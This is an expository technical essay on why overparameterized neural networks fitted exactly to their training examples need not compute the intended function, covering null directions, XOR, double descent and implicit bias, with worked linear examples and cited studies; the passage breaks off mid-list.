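# Small neural networks with more parameters than training examples: why the fitted function need not be the intended one

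## What the training examples fix and what they leave open

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. These are weights, which multiply the signals passed from one unit to the next, and biases, which units add to the signals they receive. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the examples' target outputs. Many networks, including some very small ones, have more parameters than training examples. Usually, many different parameter settings then reproduce the target outputs exactly, but these settings can give different outputs for any other input.

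The intended function is the input-output rule that the designer wants the network to follow on all inputs that matter, not only on the training examples. An exact fit, also called an interpolating solution, is any parameter setting with zero error on the training examples. If the network can compute the intended function and the training targets contain no mistakes, then a parameter setting that computes the intended function is an exact fit, but it is rarely the only one.

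The training loss measures the error on the training examples, commonly as the average squared difference between output and target. Gradient descent lowers that loss in small steps. Each step computes how the loss responds to a slight change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The held-out loss is the same measure on examples not used in training, and it estimates how well the network will do on new inputs.

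### One example and two weights

The smallest useful case has no hidden units at all. The model is w1·x1 + w2·x2, the single training example is x = (1, 2), and its target is 5. Suppose that the intended function is 5·x1, so that the designer's weights are w = (5, 0). They fit, because 5·1 + 0·2 = 5. But so does every other pair of weights with

w1 + 2·w2 = 5,

and these pairs form a whole straight line in the plane of weights. The pairs (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (−5, 5) all lie on it.

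At the input (1, 0) the model's output is w1, so the five fits just listed output 5, 3, 1, 0 and −5. The training example does not restrict this output, because for any number c, the weights w1 = c and w2 = (5 − c)/2 fit the example and give an output of c at (1, 0).

The training example fixes slightly more than one output. Every exact fit outputs 5·c at any multiple c·(1, 2) of the training input, so it outputs 10 at (2, 4). At any input that isn't a multiple of (1, 2), the exact fits disagree. Held-out data may not reveal this disagreement. If the source of the examples only ever produces inputs with x2 = 2·x1, every exact fit has a held-out loss of zero, so the loss can't be used to distinguish the weights (5, 0) from (−5, 5).

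Any two exact fits differ by a multiple of (2, −1), which leaves the output on the training example unchanged because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. The same reasoning applies to p weights and n examples. If the rows of a matrix X are the n inputs and y is the list of targets, the exact fits are the solutions of X·w = y, and the free directions are the vectors v with X·v = 0. There are p − r independent free directions, where r is the rank of X, the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a linear combination of the other remaining rows. The rank cannot exceed n, so there are at least p − n independent free directions.

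A model can have free directions and still be unable to fit its training examples. Chen and Moore (2025) state in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks* that a linear model with at least as many weights as examples can fit every choice of targets if and only if the rows of X are linearly independent.

### Null directions in a network

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, but it is nearly linear for small enough changes to them. The matrix J has one row for each training output and one column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. For a linear model, J is X. A null direction is a direction d in parameter space with J·d = 0, so moving along it does not change the training outputs to first order. The forum post *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* notes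 that J·d = 0 is again n linear equations in p unknowns, so there are at least p − n independent null directions.

The post then concludes that one exact fit implies infinitely many. This is usually true, but it can fail because a step in a null direction is only guaranteed to leave the output unchanged to first order. For example, suppose a model has output (w1² + w2²)·x and is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target 0. The model has two parameters, but its only exact fit is w = (0, 0). Both derivatives of the output are zero there, so every direction is null, yet a step in any direction raises the output.

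A small change to the target removes the exception. If the target is 0.01 instead of 0, the exact fits form a circle, and if it is −0.01, there are none. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves the general result. For a network with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions that its units apply), the set of exact fits is a smooth surface of dimension p − n, possibly empty, though an arbitrarily small change to the data may be needed first. Each example confines the parameters to a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and n such surfaces in general position meet in a surface with n dimensions fewer. At a typical exact fit, the training loss therefore curves upward in n directions and is flat, to second order, in the remaining p − n.

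Whether the surface is empty depends on the architecture. Cooper shows that, for a family of smoothed activation functions that output zero for negative inputs, the surface is non-empty when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as the next case shows.

The dimension of such a surface does not alone determine how much the functions on it differ from each other. In *Don't Stop Me Yet*, Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) built a method that moves through parameter space and stops only where the training loss is at a minimum. When they ran it on a network with seven training points, the functions it collected all passed through those points but spread apart elsewhere.

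### The XOR network

XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single unit cannot compute it, but two hidden units and an output unit can, which has made it a standard small test case. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) studies this minimal network in detail. Each of the three units has two incoming weights and a bias, so the network has nine parameters. The network used in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) also has nine parameters. Because the XOR truth table has only four rows, there are at least five null directions at an exact fit.

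The four examples are the corners of a square. If zeros and ones are the only inputs that will ever occur, the corners are the whole problem and an exact fit cannot depart from the intended function, however many parameters are spare. The picture changes once the inputs may take values in between. Suppose that the designer wants |x1 − x2|, a graded measure of how far the two inputs differ. It agrees with XOR at the corners. Now let the hidden units be ReLU units, where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the output unit simply add up what it receives. Here are three settings of the nine parameters, written out as functions:

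| Input | ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) | ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The left-hand setting is a designed network, meaning that someone chose its parameters by hand so that it computes the intended function, here |x1 − x2|, on every input. The other two settings also have zero training loss, but they give the opposite answer at the centre of the square.

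Networks found by an actual search differ in the same way. Yang and colleagues print several parameter sets that solve XOR. If we give them the input (0.5, 0.5), one set outputs about 0.97 and another about 0.03. In the first set, the two inputs enter each hidden unit with almost equal weights, so the network responds to their sum, which is the same for (0.5, 0.5) as for (0, 1). In the second, the two weights are nearly opposite, so the network responds to the difference between the inputs, which is zero at (0.5, 0.5) just as it is at (0, 0).

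Neither of these is an exact fit. Their units apply the sigmoid function, whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the outputs can approach the targets 0 and 1 but never equal them. The set of exact fits is therefore empty, which Cooper's theorem allows. Instead, there is a valley of near-fits along which the loss keeps shrinking as the parameters grow in magnitude.

### Changes that alter only the parameters

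Not every null direction is a way for the function to go wrong. Some changes of the parameters leave the network's output the same on every input. Such a change is a symmetry, and Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the two standard ones for ReLU networks:

- Swapping. Exchange two hidden units of the same layer together with all their weights and biases. The sum that reaches the next layer is the same.
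- Rescaling. Multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number k, and divide its outgoing weights by k. Because ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z), the two changes cancel.

Rescaling a hidden unit's weights is continuous, so each hidden unit gives one null direction, along which the parameters can change without changing the function. Swapping hidden units gives no null direction because it jumps from one point in parameter space to another. The XOR network has nine parameters and two hidden units, so at most 9 − 2 = 7 independent parameter directions can affect the function.

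For the right-hand setting in the table, the matrix J has four independent rows, one per corner, so there are exactly five null directions. Two of them are rescalings. A third raises the bias of the first hidden unit and lowers the output bias by the same amount, which changes the function only where x1 + x2 is below −1, far outside the square. Only the remaining two change the function inside the square. They shift and tilt the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, where the second hidden unit switches on. Shifting that line, while adjusting the outgoing weight to keep the outputs at the corners correct, can move the output at (0.75, 0.75) anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

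The number of harmless directions can vary within one architecture. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, analyze a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and seven parameters. At one parameter setting, five numbers describe the function (two bend points, two slopes and a vertical offset), which leaves two directions that don't change the function. At another setting, the function has a single bend and a single slope, and five directions don't change it.

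The activation function also affects which parameter changes leave the network's function the same. For networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), Grigsby and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the network's function determines its parameters up to swaps of hidden units and sign flips. This leaves no continuous symmetry, so any continuous movement along the set of exact fits changes the network's function somewhere, except in degenerate cases such as a hidden unit that contributes nothing.

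### What counts as an example

The n in p − n can mean several things. The number of independent equations determines how much the training examples restrict the parameters, and it can be larger or smaller than the number of items in the training file.

A second copy of (1, 2) with target 5 gives the same equation again, so it adds no restriction. (If the copy has a different target, no exact fit exists.) A new input can also add no restriction. Every exact fit already outputs 10 for (2, 4), so adding that example with target 10 rules nothing out. No number of multiples of (1, 2) can determine the weights, but one example of a different kind, (1, 0) with target 5, fixes them at (5, 0).

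Something similar holds for ReLU networks, whose functions consist of flat pieces. When the input is two-dimensional, three points that do not lie on one line determine a flat piece. Grigsby and colleagues show that, for most parameter settings, once the examples include three such points in a piece, more examples in that piece do not change the rank of J. A thousand examples may therefore impose no more independent equations on the parameters, locally, than a dozen well-placed ones.

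If a network has q outputs, each example supplies q equations, which lowers the generic dimension of the set of exact fits to p − q·n, according to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020). However, the network in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) has two outputs, the probabilities of the answers 0 and 1, and the second adds no equation because the probabilities sum to one.

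The choice of n matters most for sequences. A network that reads a string and predicts the next symbol at every step must satisfy at least one equation per step. Suppose it has 60 parameters and trains on 10 strings of 20 steps each. It has 50 more parameters than strings, but at one equation per step it must satisfy 200 equations in 60 unknowns, which would normally have no exact solution for arbitrary targets. An exact fit may still exist if the targets follow a rule that the network can compute. According to Chen and Moore, networks with fewer parameters than equations generally cannot fit generic data exactly, but some can fit data with enough structure.

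### Three reasons for a mismatch

Suppose training has ended and the network does not compute the intended function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) follows the usual division of deep learning theory into approximation (which functions a network can represent), optimisation (whether training finds good parameter values) and generalisation (how the result does beyond the training sample). If the network was designed by hand first, approximation cannot explain the failure, because someone has already written down parameters with which the network computes the intended function. Three other explanations remain, and they call for different remedies.

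In the two-weight case, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both give zero training loss, so which one gradient descent returns depends on where it starts. More examples help if they add independent equations.

**The search fails to reach the intended function.** Training may never reach the designer's setting, even if the loss is lower there than at the setting it found. This cannot happen in the two-weight model with a sensible step size, because the loss surface is a simple trough, but it can happen in networks. Chen and Moore construct zero-loss settings by hand for certain deep networks and argue that gradient descent might miss them. On XOR, some of the gradient-descent paths that Yang and colleagues traced got stuck with one of the four cases wrong. More data of the same kind does not address this problem, but a different starting point or a larger network might.

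**Another function scores better on the objective.** Training often minimises more than the error on the examples. A common addition is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of squared parameters. Both (5, 0) and (1, 2) fit the single training example exactly, but the penalty is 25λ for (5, 0) and only 5λ for (1, 2), so a perfect search would reject the designer's weights, (5, 0). More data may not fix this. If we add the example (1, 0) with target 5, (5, 0) becomes the only exact fit. But with λ = 1, the sum of squared errors plus the penalty is smallest at about (2.73, 0.91). Those weights give an output of 2.73 at (1, 0), where the intended output and the training target are both 5.

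With a designed network, one can tell these cases apart by evaluating the training objective at the designer's parameters and at the trained ones. If the two values are equal, the data and the objective allow both solutions. If the designer's value is lower, the optimiser missed a better solution. If the trained value is lower, the optimiser found a better solution than the designer's by the measure it was given, so the objective needs to change.

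## The view that the number of parameters is the fault

When a network fits its training examples but goes wrong on other inputs, the oldest explanation is that it has too many parameters. The classical advice is to use no more parameters than training examples, and preferably far fewer. Baldi (2024), in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, rejects this advice for deep networks and traces it to the least-squares linear regression of Gauss and Legendre. He also cites published recommendations of 10 and even 50 examples per parameter. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, quote the folklore that each parameter can comfortably store 1.5 bits and that a network with more capacity than that will tend to memorise its data.

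### Where the rule holds

In linear regression, the advice to use no more parameters than training examples is based on the number of independent directions in which the parameters can change without changing the predictions on those examples. If the model has p parameters, p linearly independent examples leave no such directions, so when the targets contain no mistakes, the only exact fit is the intended one.

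Noise in the targets explains the "preferably far fewer". Suppose that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and that each target is the intended output plus a random error with variance s². The excess error is the average squared gap between the fitted output and the intended output on new inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit Breiman and Freedman with the formula for the classical case, where p is at most n − 2:

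excess error = s²·p/(n − p − 1).

With n = 10 examples and p = 5 weights, the excess error is 1.25s², which is more than the noise variance of a single target. With 8 weights it is 8s². With 9 or 10 the average excess error is infinite, because some training sets contain nearly dependent inputs, and matching the noise then requires very large weights. The excess error falls to about s²/9 with ten examples per weight and about s²/49 with fifty. Neither ratio is a threshold, but a designer who follows them does get a more accurate fit.

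The rule also helps a designer who knows which inputs matter. Belkin and colleagues consider a case with 100 inputs, 40 examples and a noise variance of 1/25. The squares of the intended weights are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and sum to 1. If the model takes the inputs in order of importance, their formula gives a lowest prediction error, including noise, of about 0.12, with 14 inputs. With all 100 inputs, the error is about 0.67.

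### Larger networks that did better

Lawrence and colleagues tested the rule on a task whose intended function they knew. They took a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, gave it random weights, and recorded its outputs on random inputs. They then trained new networks on those inputs and outputs, with 10 to 50 hidden units and ten random starts for each size. The smallest had 221 parameters and the largest 1,101, and all could compute the intended function.

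With 2,000 training examples, the networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error in both training and testing. This is compatible with the rule, since those networks had only 881 parameters. With 200 examples, however, networks with 661 parameters had the lowest average test error. Networks with 5 to 9 hidden units (111 to 199 parameters) satisfied the rule but did worse, though the test error was poor at every size.

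The second task was to recognise ten people from 50 training photographs, five of each person. The networks had between 7,810 and 18,210 weights, and the largest did best on both the training photographs and 50 new ones. Even if we count a separate equation for each of the ten outputs on each photograph, the training set gives only 500 equations, far fewer than the number of weights in even the smallest network.

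These results are better evidence about the search than about exact fits. On the artificial task, none of the networks reached zero training error, although each had weights that would have achieved it. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters helped gradient descent avoid getting stuck. They expected extra parameters to do harm if the small networks reached zero error, and the larger networks' advantage to disappear with enough random starts.

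In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) studied networks that classified their training examples perfectly. They used 116 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that ranges from credit scoring to ecology. The median dataset had 601 training cases and the smallest had 10. They trained the same network on each dataset, without tuning. It had ten hidden layers of 100 units, with an average of 155 parameters per training example. They compared it with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and had won an earlier comparison of 147 classifiers on these data.

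The random forest beat the plain network on 72 of the 116 datasets, with an average lead of 2.4 percentage points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the lead to 1.5 points. The abstract's phrase "superior classification accuracy" is too strong for these numbers. One of the NIPS (2018) reviewers of the paper called the networks statistically inferior to the forests and thought it a rather weak finding that their performance had not collapsed. For the counting rule, though, that is the finding that matters. If the rule were right, a network with 155 times as many parameters as examples, fitted to noisy labels until it made no training mistakes, should be useless, but it was usually a little worse than the best method available.

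Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) studied networks with infinitely many parameters in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*. As a network's layers grow wider, training it with very small steps on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One can compute this measure, called the neural tangent kernel, without building the network. On 90 UCI datasets, a classifier using this kernel averaged 81.95% accuracy, against 81.56% for random forests and about 81% for ordinary networks. *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) again reports the kernel as the best method on 90 small UCI datasets.

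The margins are small, and Arora and colleagues used a classifier that may misclassify some training examples. But if the number of parameters were itself the fault, the infinitely wide network should have performed worst.

### Double descent

Linear regression can show how error may fall again after the count passes the threshold. When p exceeds n, someone has to choose among the exact fits, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. (Gradient descent reaches it when it starts from zero.) Write B for |b|², the sum of the squared intended weights. For p of at least n + 2, the result of Belkin and colleagues then gives

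excess error = s²·n/(p − n − 1) + B·(1 − n/p).

The first term comes from the noise. An input with p components has a squared length of about p, so weights whose squares sum to about e²/p are enough to fit an error e in its target. As p grows, smaller weights can fit the same noise, and they change the output less on new inputs.

The second term is the part of the intended weights that the fit does not recover. A minimum-norm fit has no component along any null direction, so it keeps only the part of the intended weights that lies in the span of the n training inputs. When those inputs point in random directions, their span captures a share n/p of B on average. In the two-weight example, with the single input (1, 2), the minimum-norm fit is (1, 2) and the designer's weights are (5, 0). The squared length drops from 25 to 5, a loss of four fifths compared with an average of one half, because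 (1, 2) is closer to perpendicular than to parallel to (5, 0).

For n = 10 examples the two terms come to:

| Weights p | Error from noise | Error from unrecovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25s² | 0 |
| 8 | 8s² | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | infinite | at most 0.09B |
| 12 | 10s² | 0.17B |
| 20 | 1.11s² | 0.5B |
| 100 | 0.11s² | 0.9B |
| 1,000 | 0.01s² | 0.99B |

The noise column rises to a peak around p = n and then falls below every value in the classical range. This fall is the second descent in "double descent". The last column rises towards B, the error of a model that outputs zero on every input. Adding parameters past the peak therefore reduces the error from noise but does not recover the intended weights. If s² equals B, the total at p = 100 is 1.01B, so the trained model is no better than one that ignores its input.

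When the data are clean (s² = 0), the error is zero up to p = n and then rises steadily, with no peak. In this model, a designer with perfect targets should therefore follow the classical rule exactly.

Going past the threshold can help because small models often omit inputs that matter, and the omitted inputs act as extra noise. The table doesn't show this benefit because its model always includes every input that matters. Belkin and colleagues also work out the case where 100 weak inputs all contribute and the model uses a random selection of them. With 40 examples, B = 1 and noise variance 1/25, their formula gives a prediction error of 1.04 with no inputs, about 26 with 38 inputs, 25 with 42 and 0.67 with all 100. The error is lowest with all 100 because the model omits none of the contributing inputs.

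Zhao warns that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better, and that the clean version of the curve holds for one estimator and one kind of input. Changing the input alone can alter the conclusion. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) reviews the conditions under which fitting noise exactly does almost no harm. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others.

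If there are again ten examples, but with one input of variance 1 that the intended function uses and 1,000 irrelevant inputs of variance 0.001 each, the minimum-norm fit gives the useful input about 10/11 of its intended weight. It fits most of the noise using the low-variance inputs, which hardly affects its outputs on new examples. The excess error is roughly 0.1s² + 0.01B, close to the 0.125s² of a model with a single weight, although this model has 1,001.

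Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, defend a version of the classical view. They argue that the usual plots put the wrong quantity, the raw parameter count, on the horizontal axis. Above the threshold, minimum-norm regression still fits only n numbers, where n is the number of training examples, and adding features only changes the n directions to which it fits them. An earlier experiment with decision trees had increased the parameter count by growing a single tree until it could grow no further, and then by averaging more trees. The error peaked at the switch, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak by switching earlier. When they replaced the raw count with a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on unseen examples, the curves returned to the traditional U shape. They tested this on linear regression, trees and boosting (which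 adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors), but not on neural networks.

### A small network that stores its examples

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examines the insides of small neural networks on either side of the peak. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which about ten on average were non-zero. The network was trained to compress the list into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct it. Both steps used the same weights, and each output had one bias, so the smallest version had 30,000 parameters.

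With few training examples, the network stored the examples themselves. When the two hidden numbers were plotted as coordinates, each example sat at its own corner of a regular polygon. With many examples, the network represented five of the features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. This solution works on new inputs as well as two hidden numbers allow. At dataset sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and the test loss peaked. Over part of this range, adding data made the network worse, even though none of the targets contained a mistake. Henighan and colleagues attribute the effect to the unavoidable error of compressing so many features into two numbers.

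The number of parameters does not predict where either transition occurs. Each example supplies 10,000 target values, so three examples supply as many target values as the network has parameters (30,000), yet the network kept storing examples until there were several hundred. This was possible because almost all the targets are zero and a ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so most of the "equations" are only inequalities.

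Adam Jermyn, who replicated the study, found that networks began to represent features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Changing the strength of weight decay (the penalty on squared parameters) did not change this threshold. The change came at 20,000 examples in his runs, compared with 5,000 in the original study, and nobody has explained the difference. The ten-appearances rule fit his results less well when the networks had more hidden units.

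### How many examples a network can fit in practice

The counting rule assumes that a network with more parameters than examples can fit them all. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They trained a network on a small sample, and if it classified every example correctly, they trained it from scratch on a larger sample. They repeated this until the network failed, and accepted the failure only after three more random starts had also failed. To rule out training that had stopped too early, they checked that the loss had levelled off, its gradient was close to zero, and it had no clear downward curvature in any direction.

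Standard optimisers usually fitted far fewer examples than the network had parameters. Classifying every example correctly is easier than fitting them all exactly, so the shortfall for exact fits can only be larger. Exact fits may well have existed, but training did not find them. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, were an exception. They fitted more images than they had parameters when the labels were correct, but not when the labels were random. As in the regression case, examples are partly redundant when they follow a rule that the model can express.

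Capacity therefore depends on the labels as well as the network. The more a network's capacity on real labels exceeded its capacity on random ones, the smaller the gap between its training and test performance, with correlations of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, also fitted more examples than gradient descent on the full set when the labels were correct, but not when they were random. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried only a few settings of each factor, so the exact figures may not carry over to other networks, but their results do show that a network's capacity can't be inferred from its parameter count alone.

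### Counting functions instead of parameters

Baldi goes further and argues that comparing p with n is wrong, because the data only have to determine the function, not the parameters. His simplest example is a chain of L units, each of which multiplies its input by one weight, so the output is w1·w2·…·wL·x. A single example, say x = 2 with target 6, forces the product of the weights to be 3. Every exact fit then computes 3x on every input, whether the chain has one weight or a thousand. Baldi groups parameter settings that perform identically into equivalence classes, and the training data only need to determine the class.

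This refutes the rule as a general law. But Baldi's chain is a favourable case, because its extra layers add no new functions. The number of equations needed to fix the function still equals the number of values that describe it. His larger linear example has L layers, each with m inputs and m outputs, and so L·m² weights, but the function it computes is a single m × m matrix. Each example supplies m equations, so m examples supply the m² equations needed to fix the matrix's m² entries. In the two-weight model, by contrast, every class contains one setting, and a single example leaves a line of classes that fit it. The XOR network lies between these cases. At the setting examined earlier, two of its five null directions changed the function inside the square.

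Baldi proposes a test based on information. If a network has e classes, selecting one takes log₂ e bits. He estimates that k examples with m independent binary inputs carry on the order of k·m bits, and says that overfitting may occur if this is less than log₂ e. His estimate of the information in the examples is too high for small problems. There are 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, so selecting one takes 4 bits. By his estimate, two examples carry about 4 bits, but two rows of a truth table still leave four possible functions. Only the targets distinguish the functions, and each target here provides one bit.

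The parameter count sets a minimum number of null directions, but we can't tell from it how many of them change the function or which exact fit training will return. A model with few parameters can still fit an unintended function. Suppose we cut the two-weight model down to one weight, to match its one example, (1, 2) with target 5. If we keep the weight on x1, the only exact fit is 5·x1, the intended function. If we keep the weight on x2, the only exact fit is 2.5·x2, which outputs 0 at (1, 0), where the designer wanted 5.

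## The view that the optimiser picks a suitable fit

Many theorists think the optimiser determines which exact fit training returns. The training loss is zero at every exact fit, so it can't be used to rank them, but gradient descent follows a particular path from its starting point to one of them. This preference is called implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss.

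Those who hold this view also claim that the optimiser tends to reach a good fit. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes that most of the solutions that fit the training data generalise badly, yet gradient-based training seems to find the ones that generalise well. He credits the optimiser because networks often do well on new data even without a penalty on the parameters. Bartlett and colleagues present the same idea as a conjecture, supported by results in simpler settings. In some of those settings one can prove exactly which fit training selects, but it is harder to establish whether that fit is a good one.

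### Training ends at the nearest fit

The two-weight model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, has one training example, (1, 2) with target 5. If the current error is e = w1 + 2·w2 − 5 and the loss is e²/2, the gradient is e·(1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), forwards or backwards. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the error. Starting from (0, 0), the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and approach (1, 2).

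The same reasoning works for any number of weights and examples. The gradient of the squared error is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number proportional to its current error. A null direction v satisfies X·v = 0, so it is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to every gradient, and no step can change the component of w along v.

Now suppose that training starts at w0 and ends at an exact fit w*. The difference w* − w0 is a combination of training inputs. Any other exact fit equals w* + v for some null direction v, and since v is perpendicular to w* − w0, Pythagoras' theorem gives

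|w* + v − w0|² = |w* − w0|² + |v|².

Therefore w* is the exact fit nearest to the starting weights, and if those are zero, it is the minimum-norm fit. The proof's only condition on the step size is that training converges. The proof also covers stochastic gradient descent, because the update from a small batch is still a combination of training inputs.

If training starts at (3, 0) instead, the weights move along (1, 2) until they reach (3.4, 0.8). Moving in this direction doesn't change 2·w1 − w2, so it stays at 6 throughout training. This quantity is the model's output at the input (2, −1), where the intended function, 5·x1, gives 10. Training could reach the designer's weights (5, 0) only by starting from weights that already output 10 at (2, −1), and nothing in the training example indicates that value.

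### Writing each weight as a product

The nearest-fit rule depends on which numbers the optimiser adjusts. Suppose we write w1 = u1·v1 and w2 = u2·v2 and train the four factors. The model can compute the same functions as before, but a different rule now determines which one training reaches.

Start all four factors at 0.1, so that both weights start at 0.01. If the steps are very small, the two factors of each weight stay equal, and the chain rule gives

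rate of change of wi = −2·e·xi·wi.

Each weight grows in proportion to its current size. The second weight has twice the growth rate of the first because x2 is 2 and x1 is 1, so when w1 has grown by a factor of k, w2 has grown by a factor of k². The error reaches zero when k is about 15.6, with the weights at about (0.16, 2.42). If the factors start at 0.01, the second weight has more time to outgrow the first, and the weights end at about (0.016, 2.49).

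As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the trained weights approach (0, 2.5). This is the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2) and 5 for (5, 0). Zhao describes weights near zero as sticky under this parameterisation. A weight that starts near zero stays there unless the examples push it hard for a long time, so the trained model tends to use few inputs.

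To see how the size of the start matters, it helps to begin with both weights at exactly zero. Let u1 and u2 start at a number α, and let v1 and v2 start at 0. The equations then have an exact solution, w1 = (α²/2)·sinh(2s) and w2 = (α²/2)·sinh(4s), where s increases until the example is fitted. For small s, sinh is nearly a straight line, so w2 is about twice w1, just as in the ordinary two-weight model. For large s, sinh grows exponentially and w2 runs away. A large α fits the example while s is still small, whereas a small α needs a large s:

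| Start α | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.66, 2.17) |
| 0.1 | (0.08, 2.46) |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 2.50) |

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove that this shift between the two rules occurs in a broader class of linear networks, which have no activation function. If the factors start at unequal sizes, the rule usually gives the weights unequal importance.

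Yun and colleagues also trained three kinds of two-layer linear network by gradient descent on one example, the input (1, 2) with target 1. All three kinds can compute the same linear functions, and they started at the same one. When the starting weights are small, the coefficients of the fitted function tend to (0.2, 0.4) in the fully connected network, which links every unit to every unit in the next layer. They tend to (0, 0.5) in the network of products and (0.33, 0.33) in the convolutional network. Scaled to a target of 5, the coefficients are (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (1.67, 1.67), so the networks output 1, 0 and 1.67 at the input (1, 0).

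*Non-negative Least Squares via Overparametrization* (Chou, Maly and Verdun, 2022) gives a formula for how small a start is enough to guarantee that the sum of the weights comes close to its minimum, when all factors start at the same positive number. To bring the sum within 0.1 of its minimum in the two-weight example, the formula gives a start of about 10⁻¹⁵. The exact solution shows that 0.13 is small enough, so the guarantee is far stricter than necessary here. With three factors per weight instead of two, the formula allows a much larger start of about 0.014.

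With identical positive starts, however, the weights can never become negative. If the target is −5, exact fits such as (−1, −2) exist, but training shrinks both weights to zero and stops there with an error of 5. Chou and colleagues use this restriction for problems where negative answers make no sense, such as estimating pixel brightness, but it is a failure of the search when a designer needs negative weights.

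### Classification and growth without limit

Classifiers are usually trained on a different loss, for which there may be no exact fit to reach. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the output f(x) be the predicted label. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is positive for every finite output. Suppose the model is linear and the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it, and gradient descent makes the weights grow for as long as it runs.

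The direction of the weights does converge. Bartlett and colleagues state a theorem by Soudry and others for this case. After t steps, the weights equal ŵ·log t plus a remainder that grows no faster than log log t. The vector ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which y·(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every example, where x is the input and y its label. It points in the direction that separates the two classes with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest example.

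Late in training, once an example is well classified, its loss is roughly exp(−y·(w·x)). This falls so quickly with distance from the boundary that the closest examples supply nearly all of the gradient. Training keeps pushing the boundary away from those examples, and it can do so equally for all of them only in the largest-margin direction.

For a single training example, (1, 2) with label +1, the largest-margin direction is (1, 2). If the weights start at (3, 0), 2·w1 − w2 stays at 6 throughout training, but this affects the direction of the weights less as they grow. When the output on the example is m, the tangent of the angle between the weights and (1, 2) is 6/m.

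Progress is slow because the loss is about exp(−m). At a loss of 0.00001, the output m is about 11.5 and the weights are still 28 degrees away from the direction the theorem predicts. Getting within 6 degrees requires an output of about 57 and more than 10²⁴ steps of size 1, which is too many to run in practice.

Yun and colleagues saw the same thing in experiments. They trained their three linear networks on two examples for two million steps, to losses of about 0.00001 or less, and the final directions still depended strongly on the initialisation. Vardi reports that the distance to the largest-margin direction generally shrinks like 1/log T after T steps. He also cites a result by Shamir that makes this less of a problem: long before the direction converges, a linear classifier has a large enough margin on most of the examples for a guarantee on new data.

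For networks with activation functions, Vardi describes a version of the theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It holds for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under these conditions:

- Multiplying all the parameters by a positive number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. ReLU networks satisfy this if they have no biases beyond the first hidden layer and no connections that skip layers.
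- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- Training reaches a sufficiently small loss at some point.

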